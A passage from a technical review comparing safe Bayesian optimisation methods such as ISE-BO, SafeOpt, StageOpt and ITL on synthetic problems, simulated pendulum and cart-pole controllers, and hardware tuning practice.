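| 50 random problems (2024) | MES without a safety test | 37.9% |
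| Cart-pole (2022) | StageOpt | 5.0% |
| Cart-pole (2022) | ISE | 5.5% |

The 2024 values in this table are 100 times the printed ones. Bottero and colleagues label them as percentages, but they must be fractions. The printed value for ISE-BO is 0.001, and 0.001% of the 5,000 trials (50 runs of 100) would be less than one unsafe trial, whereas a fraction of 0.001 gives about five. The 2022 figures for random constraints do make sense as percentages. A rate of 0.04% is four unsafe trials in 10,000, and the printed spread between runs fits four runs with one unsafe trial each.

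With β = 2, every certified point has at most a 2.3% risk of being unsafe under the model. On functions drawn from the model, any rule that picks only certified points should therefore have an average rate of unsafe trials no higher than 2.3%. The safe methods stayed far below this limit, so most of their trials must have been at points with a much lower risk. MES-safe's rate was about four times that of ISE-BO and SafeOpt, although all three used the same safety test, so the choice among certified points can affect how often a method runs an unsafe trial.

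The cart-pole is a pole hinged on a moving cart, and its constraint comes from a physical simulation instead of the GP. With both methods, the pole leaned too far in about one trial in 20, at least twice the 2.3% limit, most likely because the GP, with a length-scale of 0.8 and a variance of 5, described this constraint poorly. ISE was no safer than StageOpt, as expected, because both rules choose from the same faulty safe set.

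### Setting the Lipschitz constant wrongly

Bottero and colleagues designed a one-dimensional problem to show that L can be too low as well as too high. The constraint is

s(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05,

and the seed is at 0. Every setting is safe, but the margin shrinks towards 0.05 on the right, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.22. A good method should certify the left side quickly and then work on the right-hand edge.

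Progress on the right is slow for any method. With β = 2, certifying x = 1 takes evidence equivalent to two readings at that point, certifying x = 2 takes the equivalent of six, and certifying x = 3 takes the equivalent of about 20.

When L was too low, StageOpt treated almost every safe point as an expander, so it kept running trials to the left of the seed, where they were unlikely to enlarge the safe set. When L was too high, no point counted as an expander once the predictions near the right-hand edge approached zero, and StageOpt stopped exploring. The slope of the constraint is 2.7 at x = −1 and 0.05 at x = 3, so a value of L that is valid on the left is too large by a factor of more than 50 on the right. ISE, by contrast, kept choosing points near the right-hand edge.

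The 2024 paper uses a harder function for the full optimisation task, with f = s:

f(x) = e^(−x) + 15e^(−(x−4)²) + 3e^(−(x−7)²) + 18e^(−(x−10)²) + 0.41.

The domain runs from −2.4 to 10.5, and the seed is again at 0. To the left, the function rises to 11.4 at the edge of the domain. To the right, it falls to 0.66 near x = 1.6, then climbs to 15.4 at x = 4 and 18.4 at x = 10. An optimiser has to cross the low stretch to find the higher peaks, although evaluations there don't improve on the best value found so far.

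The crossing is slow because the GP prior, with a standard deviation of 7.1 and a length-scale of 0.6, implies much larger changes than the function makes there. A single exact reading of 0.66 would certify as safe only the next 0.03 of the axis. Several readings certify more because they also constrain the slope, but the steps remain small.

Bottero and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. ISE-BO first learned about the optimum on the left, then turned to the low stretch because exploring there now gave more information, and eventually found the better region. MES-safe spent most of its trials near the left-hand limit. SafeOpt made good progress through the low stretch only when L was suitable, and took longer when L was too low or too high.

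For both problems, Bottero and colleagues describe the results of StageOpt and SafeOpt only with fixed values of L. The GP-based expander test does not require a value of L, and it had already matched ISE on random functions. The results on these two problems are therefore stronger evidence against relying on L than against choosing trials by uncertainty.

### Noise that varies from place to place

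The expander test does appear in the 2022 experiment on uneven noise, and there it lost to ISE. The function has a small peak at the seed, two higher peaks on either side of it and two higher still further out, all along the first coordinate axis:

s(x) = ½e^(−|x|²) + e^(−|x−a|²) + e^(−|x+a|²) + 3e^(−|x−b|²) + 3e^(−|x+b|²) + 0.2,

where a is 2.7 along the first axis and b is 6. The noise variance is 0.05 where the first coordinate is positive or zero, and 0.5 where it is negative. The two halves of the domain are otherwise mirror images.

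Bottero and colleagues ran this comparison in nine and ten dimensions, with 70 runs in each. Every method searched along random lines, as in LineBO. After every ten exploration trials, they used an upper confidence bound to look for the best point in the current safe set and recorded the simple regret. For a given number of trials, ISE reached lower regret than both StageOpt-style exploration and the expander test.

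In 2024, Bottero and colleagues used the same function as both objective and constraint in four and six dimensions, with 30 runs in each. ISE-BO did better than SafeOpt, which did better than MES-safe. Ordinary MES was the fastest, since it could run trials anywhere.

MES-safe did well on random functions with f = s but came last here. The seed is on a peak with a value of 0.70, and the function falls to 0.42 on the way to the next peak. At first, the best point in the safe set is in the middle, so MES-safe scores points at the edge low.

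The noise matters so much because most of the domain has only a small safety margin, with the constraint close to 0.2 away from the peaks. Given the GP's prior variance of 1, certifying such a point takes as much evidence as six readings there in the quiet half and 51 in the noisy half. According to Bottero and colleagues, SafeOpt-style methods sampled both halves about equally often and stayed stuck in a smaller area around the seed. A method that runs half its trials on the noisy side needs about twice as many trials to make the same progress on the quiet side as one that samples only the quiet side.

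The symmetry of the problem favours ISE. Each peak in the noisy half has an equally high twin in the quiet half, so ISE can ignore the noisy half without missing a higher peak. If the best setting were on the noisy side, ISE-BO would run its first trials on the quiet side. SafeOpt would already have some readings on the noisy side, although it would need many more to make progress there. ISE also had the correct noise variance at every point in these tests.

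Compared with the two-dimensional tests, this experiment has more dimensions, a search along random lines, uneven noise and a function that does not come from the model. The function's peaks are as narrow as an RBF kernel with a length-scale of 0.71, while the GP assumes 1.6. The function never falls below 0.2, so no trial could be unsafe. The 2022 paper by Bottero and colleagues also includes a five-dimensional problem with noise that is equal everywhere, which could have separated the effect of dimension from that of noise, but it describes only ISE's progress on that problem and does not compare it with another rule.

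A simpler rule might also have brought much of the benefit. An engineer could choose the safe point, or the SafeOpt expander, where a reading gives the most information about the whole function, a measure that already accounts for the noise. If σ_n² is 0.3 at two points on opposite sides, a reading gives 0.97 nats on the quiet side and 0.24 on the noisy side. Under this rule, the engineer would move to the noisy side only when σ_n² there was more than ten times as large as on the quiet side.

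Neither of Bottero and colleagues' papers reports a test of such a rule. Their results show that accounting for noise helps, but not how much of the gain comes from ISE's focus on the safety of other settings.

### Simulated controllers

Tests on controllers are closer to engineering problems because their constraints are not sampled from a GP. In the inverted pendulum test that introduced the task, ISE chose trials near the edge of the safe set and eventually certified all the safe pairs of gains. Bottero and colleagues show a single run, with 400 time steps per trial and no competing method, so the test shows that ISE can map the safe set but not that it does so faster than another rule.

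The cart-pole test compares ISE with a competitor, StageOpt. The controller has three gains, which multiply the pole's angle, its angular velocity and the cart's velocity. A setting of the gains is safe if the pole never leans more than 0.28 radians (about 16 degrees) during 200 time steps. Over 100 runs, ISE and StageOpt certified the true safe set at a similar rate, and both eventually certified all of it.

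For the simulated Furuta pendulum, Bottero and colleagues tuned two gains with separate functions f and s, and repeated the test 30 times. ISE-BO and SafeOpt again performed about equally well, and both eventually found the best safe setting. MES-safe took longer to find it. Ordinary MES found the optimum quickly because here the best safe setting was also the best setting overall.

In these problems, with two or three parameters and a single noise variance for the whole domain, an engineer who already has a well-tuned SafeOpt would gain little from switching to ISE-BO. Someone starting from scratch might still prefer ISE-BO because it needs neither L nor a grid. Computing time could also affect the choice, but the 2022 paper gives only a total of 77,020 hours for all its experiments, including early evaluations, not broken down by method.

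### ITL and VTL

Hübotter and colleagues compared ITL and its variance-based version, VTL, with uncertainty sampling without a safety constraint. The targets formed a small region inside the sample set, and the function had an RBF kernel. Over ten repetitions, ITL and VTL reduced uncertainty about the targets faster than uncertainty sampling. They also outperformed a version of uncertainty sampling confined to the targets, because readings just outside the region helped too. As expected, ITL was faster at reducing the targets' joint entropy and VTL at reducing their total variance.

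ITL's advantage over uncertainty sampling grew as the target region became smaller relative to the domain. If the same pattern holds in safe optimisation, where the target set starts out large, ITL would have only a small lead until the readings had ruled out many settings.

The safe optimisation tests consist of a one-dimensional problem, a two-dimensional problem and a simulated quadcopter whose controller must not let it crash. Hübotter and colleagues repeated the first two 10 times and the quadcopter test 25 times. They used four competitors:

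- SafeOpt with the true Lipschitz constants, which an engineer would not have
- SafeOpt with Lipschitz constants estimated from the GP
- a heuristic version of SafeOpt
- ISE on its own, without the MES score

ITL and VTL did as well as or better than the existing methods in all three tasks. Hübotter and colleagues attribute the lead over SafeOpt on the one-dimensional problem and the quadcopter task to less cautious expansion and to exploration that avoids directions already known to be poor. ISE did poorly on the two-dimensional problem because it is designed only to expand the safe set and does not use the objective. VTL was generally slightly ahead of ITL, which Hübotter and colleagues attribute to VTL's better fit with the safety test.

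Neither ITL nor VTL violated a constraint. Expected improvement weighted by the probability of feasibility did.

The result against SafeOpt with the true constants rules out a badly chosen L as the explanation. The result against ISE is less informative because simple regret puts any rule that ignores the objective at a disadvantage. ISE-BO would have been a fairer comparison, but its designers did not test it against ITL. Hübotter and colleagues designed the two synthetic problems to expose weaknesses in existing methods, so the size of ITL's lead there may not carry over to other tasks. They also found that the better way of choosing ITL's targets, either all potential optima or a sample weighted by how likely each is to be the best, depended on the task.

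ITL's other large test has no safety constraint and involves choosing labelled training examples for an image classifier. One task used handwritten digits, with 3, 6 and 9 as the targets, and the other used ten categories of photographs from a collection with 100 categories. A GP built from the neural network's internal representation of the images supplied the correlations.

ITL and VTL produced more accurate classifiers than random selection and every other method compared. ITL picked images from the target categories more than twice as often as a search for the images most similar to the targets. Similarity search did well at first but soon fell behind when it chose images in batches, because it picked images that resembled one another. ITL avoids this repetition by counting only the information that earlier choices have not supplied. The experiment supports the general idea of learning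 about chosen targets, but its sample set never changes, whereas a safe optimiser must establish that new settings are safe before it can try them.

### What engineers use on hardware

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers in which Bayesian optimisation tuned a controller directly on hardware. In 57 of them, the researchers used the basic method, without unknown constraints or special treatment of safety. The most popular extensions include safe exploration, unknown constraints and tuning for changing operating conditions. The vast majority of the studies tuned fewer than ten parameters.

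Where safety matters, engineers mostly use SafeOpt and its variants. The review's examples include safe optimisation on a real Furuta pendulum in 2021. Menn and colleagues applied a Lipschitz-based safe method to the steering control of a car in 2024. The review's discussion of safe optimisation does not mention ISE, ISE-BO or ITL. According to the review, the available methods in general are more advanced than those engineers use outside laboratory demonstrations.

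Most safe applications on hardware use a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter 3/2 and short length-scales, which allows rougher functions than the RBF kernel in Bottero and colleagues' simulations. In the one-reading example with β = 2, switching to the Matérn kernel at the same length-scale would shrink the safe set's reach from 0.82 to 0.61 on either side of the seed. Each reading would also give less information about nearby settings, and the tests with RBF kernels do not show how that would change the ranking of the rules.

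Besides using a constant β, engineers typically fix the kernel's parameters before the run, although it is often unclear how to choose them. Wischnewski and colleagues, who tuned the controller of an autonomous racing car in 2019, reported safety violations caused by incorrect kernel parameters.

The MES half of ISE-BO is closer to current practice. Stenger and colleagues recommend MES as a starting point for noisy problems with few parameters, because the only thing to tune is the accuracy of its approximations. They cite a benchmark of ten simulated controllers in which MES and expected improvement performed about equally well on average, and the upper confidence bound slightly worse. Across the field, they find no acquisition function clearly best for tuning controllers. The constrained version of MES has also been used on hardware, in a setting where trials may break the constraint.

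Stenger and colleagues point out that the field has no standard benchmark problems for control, so they have started TuneControl, a small open collection of tuning tasks that other researchers can add to. Shared tasks like these would let researchers compare ISE-BO, GoOSE and ITL on problems that none of the methods' designers had chosen.
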